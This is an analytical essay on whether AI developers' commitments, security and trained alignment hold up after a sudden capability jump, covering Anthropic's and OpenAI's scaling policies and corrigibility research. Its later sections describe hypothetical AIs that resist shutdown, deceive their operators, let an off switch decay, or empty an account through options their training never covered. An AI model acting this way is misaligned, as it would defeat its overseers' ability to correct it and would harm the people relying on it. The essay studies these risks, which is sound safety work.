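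Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access could spread the benefits of AI, reduce the concentration of power and strengthen defences against misuse. They are unsure how these benefits compare with the risks for different dangers. But for models that could rapidly become capable of causing extreme catastrophes, they favour caution until someone has shown that society can withstand the attacks.

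Theft is a poor way to share power because the most likely beneficiaries are states and criminal groups. A developer with secure weights can still publish them later, and a government can require it to give others access. If the weights are stolen, the developer can no longer choose whether to release them. Deciding who should have a model can therefore stay separate from deciding how well to guard it, although companies that profit from exclusive access may prefer to treat the two as one decision.

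Strict security could make outside scrutiny harder. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest internal clearance could enter the protected areas unescorted, so work like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would take longer to arrange. If a jump happened inside such a facility, outsiders might learn of it very late.

Caps on outgoing data would hardly hinder outside evaluators, because a 5 MB report of test results uses only 0.5% of a 1 GB daily allowance. Developers could also vet evaluators in advance or escort them. Clymer and colleagues demand both that developers have strong security and that they quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including risks from models used internally. Physical access alone would not be enough for evaluators, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings showed.

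## Do commitments made in advance hold when a jump comes?

A developer that decides in advance when it will stop can think the decision through before it has a valuable new model to give up. The commitment still helps after a capability jump if it takes effect without anyone having to recognise the danger first, and if the people who would profit from continuing can't cancel it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main commitments let the companies make the final decision. But in the second half of 2026, both companies held back some work without waiting for proof of danger.

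### Why decide beforehand

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan today may no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out, even if everything has gone as expected. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be better than letting them flood. The government ends up paying, and would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

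A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Suppose a company can gain trust worth 3 units (all figures are invented) by promising to pause for three months if a model crosses a certain threshold. The company would lose 10 units by pausing and sees a one-in-ten chance that it will have to. The expected loss is 1 unit, so it makes the promise. When a model does cross the threshold, the company would lose 12 units of trust by breaking the promise, more than the 10 it would lose by pausing, so it pauses. But if a jump has made the new model three times as valuable, the company would lose 30 units by pausing and is better off breaking the promise. A jump might also frighten the company's leaders into keeping the promise, but only if they notice the danger.

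Stock exchanges avoid this problem with automatic trading halts. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. Nobody has to argue during a panic about whether the fall is serious. Trading stopped this way four times in March 2020.

A badly chosen trigger may not last long. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule that closed trading for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell while they still could, and the market closed early on two of the first four days. The regulator then suspended the rule. AI developers might likewise hurry to finish a training run if they expected a halt soon.

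### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described the equivalent for AI. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model if they are missing. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does. Developers also don't have to pay for the safeguards until they need them.

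The weak point of an if-then commitment is detecting when its condition has been met. A stock exchange can track the value of an index from second to second, and everyone accepts the figure. Nobody can continuously measure a model's ability to build weapons or break into networks, so a model can meet the condition before anyone knows.

Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its share sale that it had not always recognised significant accelerations in its models' development straight away and might miss them in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In the same prospectus, Anthropic also warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

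### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

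Anthropic loosened several smaller commitments before it dropped the pause. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. It had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often instead of well. It also gave up a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. These reasons are sensible, but the changes made it easier for a jump to go unnoticed.

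Anthropic also promised early on to define the safeguards and warning signs for each level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the change log shows that Anthropic had dropped the promise two months before the release. The promise would have been especially useful in a jump, because if a model had skipped a level, Anthropic would at least have had a plan already written.

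Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, Anthropic said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

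The current policy promises a delay in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are safe.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

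A jump at Anthropic could put it far enough ahead to trigger its promise about its lead. But the company would need clear evidence about unreleased models that its rivals keep secret. A jump at a competitor would release Anthropic from the promise, although two companies would then have very capable models instead of one. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Critics see version 3.0 as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give assurance about the risks. Amodei answered Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls version 3.0 a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at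 any time and readers have to trust the company.

Time inconsistency would predict this retreat, since the promise became harder to keep as dangerous models got closer. But Anthropic's argument about competitors could also be correct, and the company changed its policy openly, before the situation it feared had arisen. Outsiders can't easily tell an honest change of mind from a convenient one, which is a good reason to want commitments that the company can't revise by itself.

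### A threshold for accelerating research

The part of the current policy that matters most for jumps is its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as reached if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. The July 2026 version sets three conditions for this:

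1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would have expected without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.
2. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If a year of progress used to multiply effective compute (computing power and efficiency combined) by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

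This threshold suits fast progress better than most because the word "expects" lets Anthropic act on a forecast. A doubling in the rate of progress would take longer to detect from observed scores. If the company's capabilities index had been rising by 15 points a year, doubling that rate would add only 1.25 points a month to the expected score. If each model's score is uncertain by 3 points either way, the difference would take more than two months to stand out.

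The threshold is less suited to a single jump. If people at Anthropic invented a training method that added 20 points overnight, and progress then returned to its old pace, automation would not have caused the jump. The new model might still be dangerous, but this part of the policy wouldn't cover it unless the model could also replace the research staff.

The threshold may also come late even when automation is the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour is needed to double overall progress. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so a doubling implies that algorithms are improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes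 nine times as much labour. Doubling overall progress therefore takes roughly four to nine times as much effective labour at first. Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten, because researchers use up the easy discoveries faster.

These numbers are very uncertain, but they suggest an earlier warning sign. Under the same assumptions, tripling effective labour would speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.7 times, before overall progress had doubled. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards.

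### When did Anthropic cross it?

Anthropic and outside reviewers gave different answers in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

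In September, as Mowshowitz recalls, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not conclude that progress had doubled. In early November, the company added to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, METR published an estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

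On 10 November, Anthropic partly agreed. In a second amendment to the prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since theA amendment concerns the direction of the company's research and the documentation concerns a single model.

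METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the warning could have come nearly four months before Anthropic's announcement. At METR's estimate of the current pace, Anthropic's models would have gained about 9 index points in that time. The delay could have happened without anyone hiding anything, because the measurements were ambiguous and the definition was hard enough to apply that Anthropic revised it in both April and July.

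### What reaching the threshold changed

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans a set of safeguards for it instead:

- ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its paid bug-hunting programmes
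- risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its goal for internal attack testing on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The company compared an automated system with the bug-hunting programmes for its biological weapons filters. This work is useful after a jump because the company can test the filters faster after each new model. It doesn't show that the filters would hold against attackers using a model much more capable than any in the test.

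The policy is less clear about when outside review becomes compulsory. Anthropic must get a full external review if a heavily redacted risk report covers "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the automated research threshold. In November, it concluded that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 had not, so a strict reader could argue that no highly capable model exists yet. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating its next risk report as if it covered a highly capable model.

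On 30 November, Amodei announced steps beyond what the policy required. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security and safety by then. It had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. During the delay, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

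This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety without a binding promise to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay shows more willingness to slow down than he expected, but the decision still depended on the views of the people in charge in November 2026.

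### OpenAI acts before proof

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a much plainer rule for stopping. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

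OpenAI has a leading and a lagging indicator of Critical capability in self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is improvement from one generation of models to the next in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI's models would make 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator was confirmed, so any earlier warning would have to come from the leading indicator.

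OpenAI has sometimes acted before confirming how capable a model was. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, and paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter controls. It formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, more than three weeks later. If OpenAI had waited for that classification, it would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under its old controls.

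This reverses the usual role of missing evidence. If a developer stops only when it has proof of danger, it continues whenever the tests are unclear. If it stops whenever it can't rule out danger, unclear tests are enough. The difference is most important right after a jump, when most of the developer's evidence is about weaker models. An invented set of 100 models shows what each rule costs:

| | Tests clearly reassuring | Tests unclear | Tests clearly alarming |
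|---|---|---|---|
| 95 harmless models | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 dangerous models | 0 | 3 | 2 |

A developer that waits for proof of danger before stopping a model stops two of the five dangerous models and no harmless ones. If it instead stops every model whose safety it doubts, it catches all five but also stops 20 harmless models. At two weeks per stop, it loses 40 weeks to false alarms to catch three more dangerous models. That delay is worthwhile if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if it is a minor nuisance.

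Under the safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for frontier reinforcement learning runs, a large run would pause unless staff could show that continuing was safe enough. How well this works after a jump depends on the argument they make. An argument that the model is too weak to do serious harm no longer holds after a jump, but much of the argument still holds if it relies on the model running on an isolated network where it can't reach anything valuable.

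In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts that an early safety argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations" when an AI system might sabotage its developers' work. Such an argument should come with an expiry date or a limit on how much further training it covers.

OpenAI can still waive its own precautions. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Those leaders were cautious with Astra, but they could decide differently next time.

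### Who can waive a commitment?

Commitments differ in what happens after an unnoticed jump and in who can set them aside:

| Type of commitment | After a jump that nobody has noticed | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary promise | No effect until the developer discovers the danger | The developer |
| Default stop | Work pauses until someone provides evidence about the new model | Whoever judges the evidence, usually the developer |
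| Embedded outside evaluators | Outsiders may notice sooner, but need a way to stop the work | The developer, unless a contract or law protects their access |
| Statute | Works if its trigger doesn't depend on finding the danger | The legislature, or a regulator that can grant exemptions |
| Conditional international agreement | Works only if governments can see whether others are complying | Any government that withdraws |

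At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must also approve. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, however, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect. A compulsory notice period of, say, 90 days would at least prevent the company from rewriting a commitment in the week it became hard to keep.

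Embedded evaluators could shorten the time between a jump and its discovery. Anthropic has committed to having them inside the company. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder McCandlish argues that reviewers with more access are better placed to point out situations like the current acceleration. But embedded evaluators would not be enough on their own. METR had unusually good access and still could not publish most of its best evidence. Evaluators who find a dangerous jump also need to be able to report it to someone with the power to stop the work.

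Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors begins whenever the company has trained a model that advances the frontier, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The wait therefore doesn't depend on anyone discovering a dangerous capability first. Someone still has to judge whether the model advances the frontier, but a company could avoid this judgement by applying the rule to every large new model.

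Two weeks is not much time to examine a model. METR's assessment took eleven weeks (77 days), which would fit within the 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's recommended range but not within a 60-day wait. But a longer wait would slow research more. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. If a new model is ready about every six weeks, a 14-day wait takes up a third of the time before the next one is ready. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, one or two newer models would be finished before the company could use the first for this research.

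Amodei wants Congress to make such a wait compulsory and to let a qualified agency extend it. A company couldn't waive a law once it had a valuable model, and its competitors would have to wait too. But the agency could make mistakes, or the companies it regulates could influence it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, as objecting that Amodei has no plan for overseeing the officials who would control development. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. A fixed minimum wait would give officials less discretion to abuse, since they could only lengthen it.

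A law also takes time to pass. If Congress took a year, Anthropic's models would gain more than 28 index points in that time at the pace METR estimates. Lawmakers therefore have to act before the jump the law is meant to address, when the case for the law looks weakest.

International agreements are easier to get out of than laws, because no world government enforces them. A country can withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice, for example. A notice period would still be useful for AI, because other governments would learn of a country's plan to resume training before it did so. A secret breach would give them no warning, so an agreement also needs inspections or some technical way of detecting large training runs.

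### False alarms and the wrong danger

Every false alarm makes the next halt harder to defend. If a company stops ten times and finds nothing wrong, its staff and investors will want a looser rule, as Chinese officials did after four days. Short stops that cause little disruption would help a rule survive. For instance, a developer could pause for two days to run more tests and extend the pause only if the results were still unclear. It could also keep the old model in service while it examined the new one, so that customers lost nothing they already had.

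A company can also promise to guard against a danger that never arises, and then face a different one. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company decided that the abilities it had described didn't justify those safeguards and replaced the requirement with further testing. Keeping the original promise might have used up money and attention without making anyone safer.

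A framework can also err by leaving a danger out. OpenAI's framework set High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not for autonomous replication or the undermining of safeguards, which it listed as subjects for further research. If a model that had already reached High or Critical in another area suddenly became good at disabling its monitors, OpenAI would have to strengthen its case for the safeguards. Otherwise, the framework set no specific level of that ability at which OpenAI had to stop.

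Nobody can list every danger in advance. General triggers, such as an unexpectedly large rise across many tests, cover more possibilities than a list of specific threats, though they also cause more false alarms. A developer could use a general trigger for a brief pause and specific thresholds for anything longer.

### The cost of stopping alone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues for restraint because safety work takes time. If people don't have enough time to make each generation of AI safe before they build the next, they will eventually build one they can't control. AI systems may do most of the safety research, but how much they get done still depends on how long they have. After a jump, developers need time to find out what the new model can do and which of their earlier results still apply.

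A company that stops alone can gain only as much time as its lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". If a company is four months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about a third of its lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei described his company's delay as very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If a company keeps waiting after its lead is gone, someone else will build the dangerous model, though the company might still do safety research that is useful to others.

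Stopping together would give us much more time, and Carlsmith thinks it may be easier than people assume. Many see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He imagines two countries, with a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if yours builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose, using invented values, that survival is worth 100 to you if your country leads, 60 if the rival leads and 80 if neither rushes. Suppose also that your country wins if both race.

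| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You rush** | 50% of 100 = 50 | 50% of 100 = 50 |
| **You hold back** | 40% of 60 = 24 | 90% of 80 = 72 |

With these numbers, each side does best by matching the other, whether that means rushing or holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. To hold back, each side mainly needs confidence that the other will too. Here, holding back is better as long as you think the chance that the rival is secretly rushing is below about 46 per cent. Inspections that lower this suspicion could keep both sides from rushing even if nobody could punish a cheat.

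A jump could upset such an arrangement. If one country's models suddenly improved, the other might take this as proof of cheating, even if the improvement came from an honest discovery. An agreement should therefore set out what a country must disclose after a jump, and how quickly. Carlsmith also warns that some leaders may not believe in the danger. They would rush regardless of what others did, so the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

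He also worries that collective restraint could concentrate power in whoever controls the remaining AI projects, or give ground to authoritarian governments. And he fears an "overhang", in which unused progress builds up and arrives all at once when the restraint ends.

A halt could itself cause a jump by creating an overhang. Suppose a developer stops training large models for six months, but its researchers keep improving their methods and its suppliers keep delivering chips. The first model after the halt might contain six months of progress at once. The developer could reduce this risk by resuming with a smaller model, testing it, and increasing the scale gradually. It would do best to commit to that schedule before the halt begins, because people will be impatient when it ends.

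## Does alignment built in during training carry over?

Good behavior that a developer trains into a model is already there when a capability jump happens, even if nobody notices the jump, but the developer trained and tested that behavior in a weaker system. Experiments on small models show that behavior learned early can survive some further training. No experiment has tested whether it survives a sudden jump in capability.

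Suppose a company trains an assistant not to move money without permission. The assistant can move money only by filling in a payment form, so the training rewards it for asking before it uses the form. "Ask before moving money" and "ask before using the form" produce the same behaviour throughout training, and the company's tests can't show which rule the assistant learned. A successor that can also trade shares, or talk a clerk into making a transfer, has options the training never covered. If it learned the narrower rule, it can use those options to empty the account without asking and without breaking that rule.

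### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument that alignment won't carry over comes from Nate Soares of MIRI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) calls the moment of failure a "sharp left turn". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, an AI becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It needs no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving for rocketry.
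2. This happens because very different kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares pictures these lessons as a well that a system slides into if training pushes it far enough.
3. Good thinking can serve almost any goal, and there is no similar well that draws an AI's goal towards the one its developers want.
4. An AI will achieve more of most goals if it keeps running, so better thinking works against any trained habit of accepting shutdown.
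5. The AI's alignment therefore fails at about the time its capabilities leap.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy, but then one system takes the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in capability. Its training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

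A sudden capability jump doesn't require the system to rewrite itself. Soares means the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and humans acquired it without understanding their own brains.

Useful thinking skills plausibly carry over from one field to another, but it is much less obvious that an AI that thinks well must also pursue its goals so consistently that it resists shutdown. One reader of the post asked why AI couldn't become very good at science long before it reaches that level of consistency. The reader compared Soares to someone before the industrial revolution who discovers that matter and energy are equivalent and predicts that people with powerful engines will soon make large amounts of matter. That person is right about the principle, but making that much matter takes far more energy than anyone has. If AI is similar, very capable systems could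 still accept correction for a long time.

The argument also combines several claims that could be wrong independently of each other. Capabilities might generalise to many fields without the old alignment methods failing, or the methods might fail slowly enough for people to repair them. Soares's conclusion doesn't strictly require capabilities to improve suddenly, or in every field at once, but either would make it harder for people to intervene.

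Gaining a single missing skill could cause a sudden capability jump. Suppose a model can plan, write software and read scientific papers, but retains nothing from one task to the next. If its developer gives it a lasting memory, it can build on its own results, and abilities that had been improving slowly may all become much more useful in the same week. All of its alignment training would have taken place before it had that memory.

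A well-aligned model might protect its own alignment through such a change. If it wants what its developers want, and can foresee that a new way of thinking would alter its goals, it has a reason to avoid that way of thinking or report it. Similarly, some people stay out of casinos for fear of becoming gamblers. The model would need to be able to reflect on its goals before it gained the more dangerous abilities. This seems possible, because language models could discuss their goals before they could carry out long plans well.

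But the payment assistant shows why preserving a goal may not be enough. The assistant keeps the goal it started with, which was slightly wrong, and the error begins to matter only when the assistant has more options.

Soares's position is hard to test in advance. He expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so he sees their good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way. He admits this is inconvenient, since people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain capability levels without a turn, though he can't name those levels beforehand. Nobody has to accept a prediction that offers so few chances to refute it, but it is still a good reason not to treat high alignment scores as strong evidence about a much more capable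 successor.

### What human evolution can tell us

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to spread their genes. Those drives produced roughly the right behaviour while people had few options. Humans then became far more capable, worked out what evolution had been selecting for, and invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

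In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that this example is almost no evidence about AI, because the human leap had a cause that AI training doesn't share. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost, and only genetic changes accumulate. Once people could pass on what they learned, that learning accumulated too. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. On that assumption, if culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, human knowledge grows about 100,000 times as fast as it would through evolution alone.

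AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their compute into training one large model, while in evolution nearly all of the "compute" went to learners that soon died. Pope therefore doesn't think there is a billion times more unused learning that a new method could suddenly make available to developers.

He also rejects the comparison between condom use and misaligned AI. Each generation learns afresh, and nobody today grew up on the ancient savannah and then moved to a modern city. Modern humans are therefore more like new models trained on different data than like an old model that behaves differently in a new setting.

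Pope's explanation weakens the evolutionary analogy considerably, but evolution is still relevant because people can learn from past cases that differ from the present in some ways. His picture of animals is also too simple, because some pass on skills. Young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching older ones.

Pope accepts that AI could still take off quickly by other routes. AI systems might do a growing share of AI research, or they might gather their own training data, for example through very fast cycles of biological experiments. He expects alignment methods mostly to keep working if AI does more of the research. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects none of the techniques to conflict catastrophically with any of the advances, even though the developers made no effort to avoid such conflicts. A new model design might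 make the existing settings for training with human feedback work less well, but ordinary engineering could fix that. He makes an exception for techniques that read a model's internal workings, because those may differ in a new design.

He is more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data. A model gets most of its values from its data, and repeated rounds of refinement could move those values away from human ones.

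Pope's list is decent evidence that researchers can adapt their alignment methods when models change, but after an unnoticed jump, the methods have to work before anyone has adapted them.

A later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also finds evolution a poor analogy and offers an alternative. In it, a clever but not all-knowing demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar and a drive to explore, checks that they do well in Africa as it is then, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, contraceptives, and people who explore imaginary worlds without leaving the house. The drives she chose still work as she designed them, but people have used their knowledge to create options she never tested.

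Ev is more like an AI developer than evolution is, because she designs the learning process and the drives directly. Her mistake is also more relevant to a capability jump than evolution's. A system that can generate ideas, judge which are sound and build on them will keep creating situations that its training didn't cover. Failed predictions can correct its false beliefs in those situations, but nothing comparable corrects bad values.

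There is a serious argument that values carry over better than skills, because people can judge outcomes they don't know how to bring about. Someone who couldn't make a dangerous virus can still oppose making one. If a model learns such preferences from people, they already apply to many things it can't yet do, and it can ask when in doubt. This seems right about what a model can understand, but a model might understand its developers' wishes and still not act on them, which is what Soares fears.

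Unlike Ev, who stayed away for 100,000 years, developers can watch their systems, correct them, and update their own instructions as new options appear. This is a great advantage, but a capability jump between two checks takes away much of it.

### Will a more capable AI still accept correction?

If a model were corrigible, meaning that it accepted correction and shutdown, developers wouldn't have to get its values exactly right. They could fix its faults after a capability jump, provided that its corrigibility had survived.

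*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) showed how hard this is to specify. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of value from finishing its task. It does better by stopping people from pressing the off switch if shutdown is worth 0 to it, and by getting them to press it if shutdown is worth 20. Conitzer's shutdown valve uses the second effect on purpose.

One approach is to give the AI, after a shutdown, the utility it would otherwise have gained, so that shutting down and continuing are worth the same to it. The AI then has no reason to interfere with the off switch, but no reason to maintain it either. If maintaining the wiring would reduce its utility by 0.1 units, the AI does better by letting the wiring decay. If it builds a second AI to help with the task, it has no reason to give that AI an off switch. Soares and his colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

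Their analysis applies to an idealised agent that always maximises a single number. Today's language models are much less consistent, and many stop when told to. The problem becomes more serious if greater capability makes AI systems more like the idealised agent, as Soares expects.

Paul Christiano was far more hopeful in a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*. He argued that a roughly corrigible AI will help people find and repair its remaining faults, because they want it to, and will try to make any successor corrigible. If he is right, alignment does have a basin of attraction, and a broad one, in which a system that starts close enough to corrigible becomes more so.

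Even then, a jump might carry a system out of the basin. In an invented example, people can correct a system only while its error is below 10. The error starts at 4. Each step up in capability multiplies it by 1.5, and correction after each step halves it. If the system takes five steps one at a time, the error never goes above 6. If it takes all five at once, the error rises to about 30, which is too large to correct.

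Christiano could reply that a corrigible AI would correct itself as it grew more capable, without waiting for people to do it. That would help a great deal, but the AI would have to work out which of its new options people would object to, and people might not know until someone had explained the options to them.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, extended Christiano's idea in *CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target". He proposes training an AI to be corrigible and giving it no other ultimate goal, so that it has nothing to weigh against correction. An AI that also wanted to cure diseases, for example, would have a reason to resist any correction that it thought would lead to patients' deaths.

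This removes one source of pressure that could grow with capability, though it doesn't guarantee that training will produce exactly the intended goal. Harms's proposal also gives a lot of power to whoever is entitled to correct the AI. An AI with no values of its own wouldn't refuse a tyrant for moral reasons, so after a jump it would matter even more who controlled it. Current practice differs from the proposal, since developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless at once.

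### Teaching good conduct early

Developers do most of their alignment training after pre-training. Some researchers try to shape a model's behavior during pre-training, hoping that it will be more deeply ingrained and that later training will be less likely to weaken it. Resistance to later training matters because a capability jump may itself come from later training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn how to behave from what their training text says about AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on at least 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes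 situations for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then described thousands of situations and asked each model to choose between two actions. The misaligned action was always tempting, for example because it would help an AI gain resources or avoid shutdown. The invented documents covered only some of these situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

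| What the model read | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it helped just as much in situations that no document had covered. The model seems to have learned something more general than the right answers to particular questions. This is encouraging, although all the situations were of a kind people had already thought of and written about.

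All four models then went through the same later training, on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless after this training, the model that had read the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model that had read ordinary text.

So the effect lasted, but it didn't have to withstand much. The conversations amounted to less than 1 per cent of the text in the first stage, and Tice and colleagues didn't use the long reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Earlier data suggest that this kind of training can cause a jump in capability.

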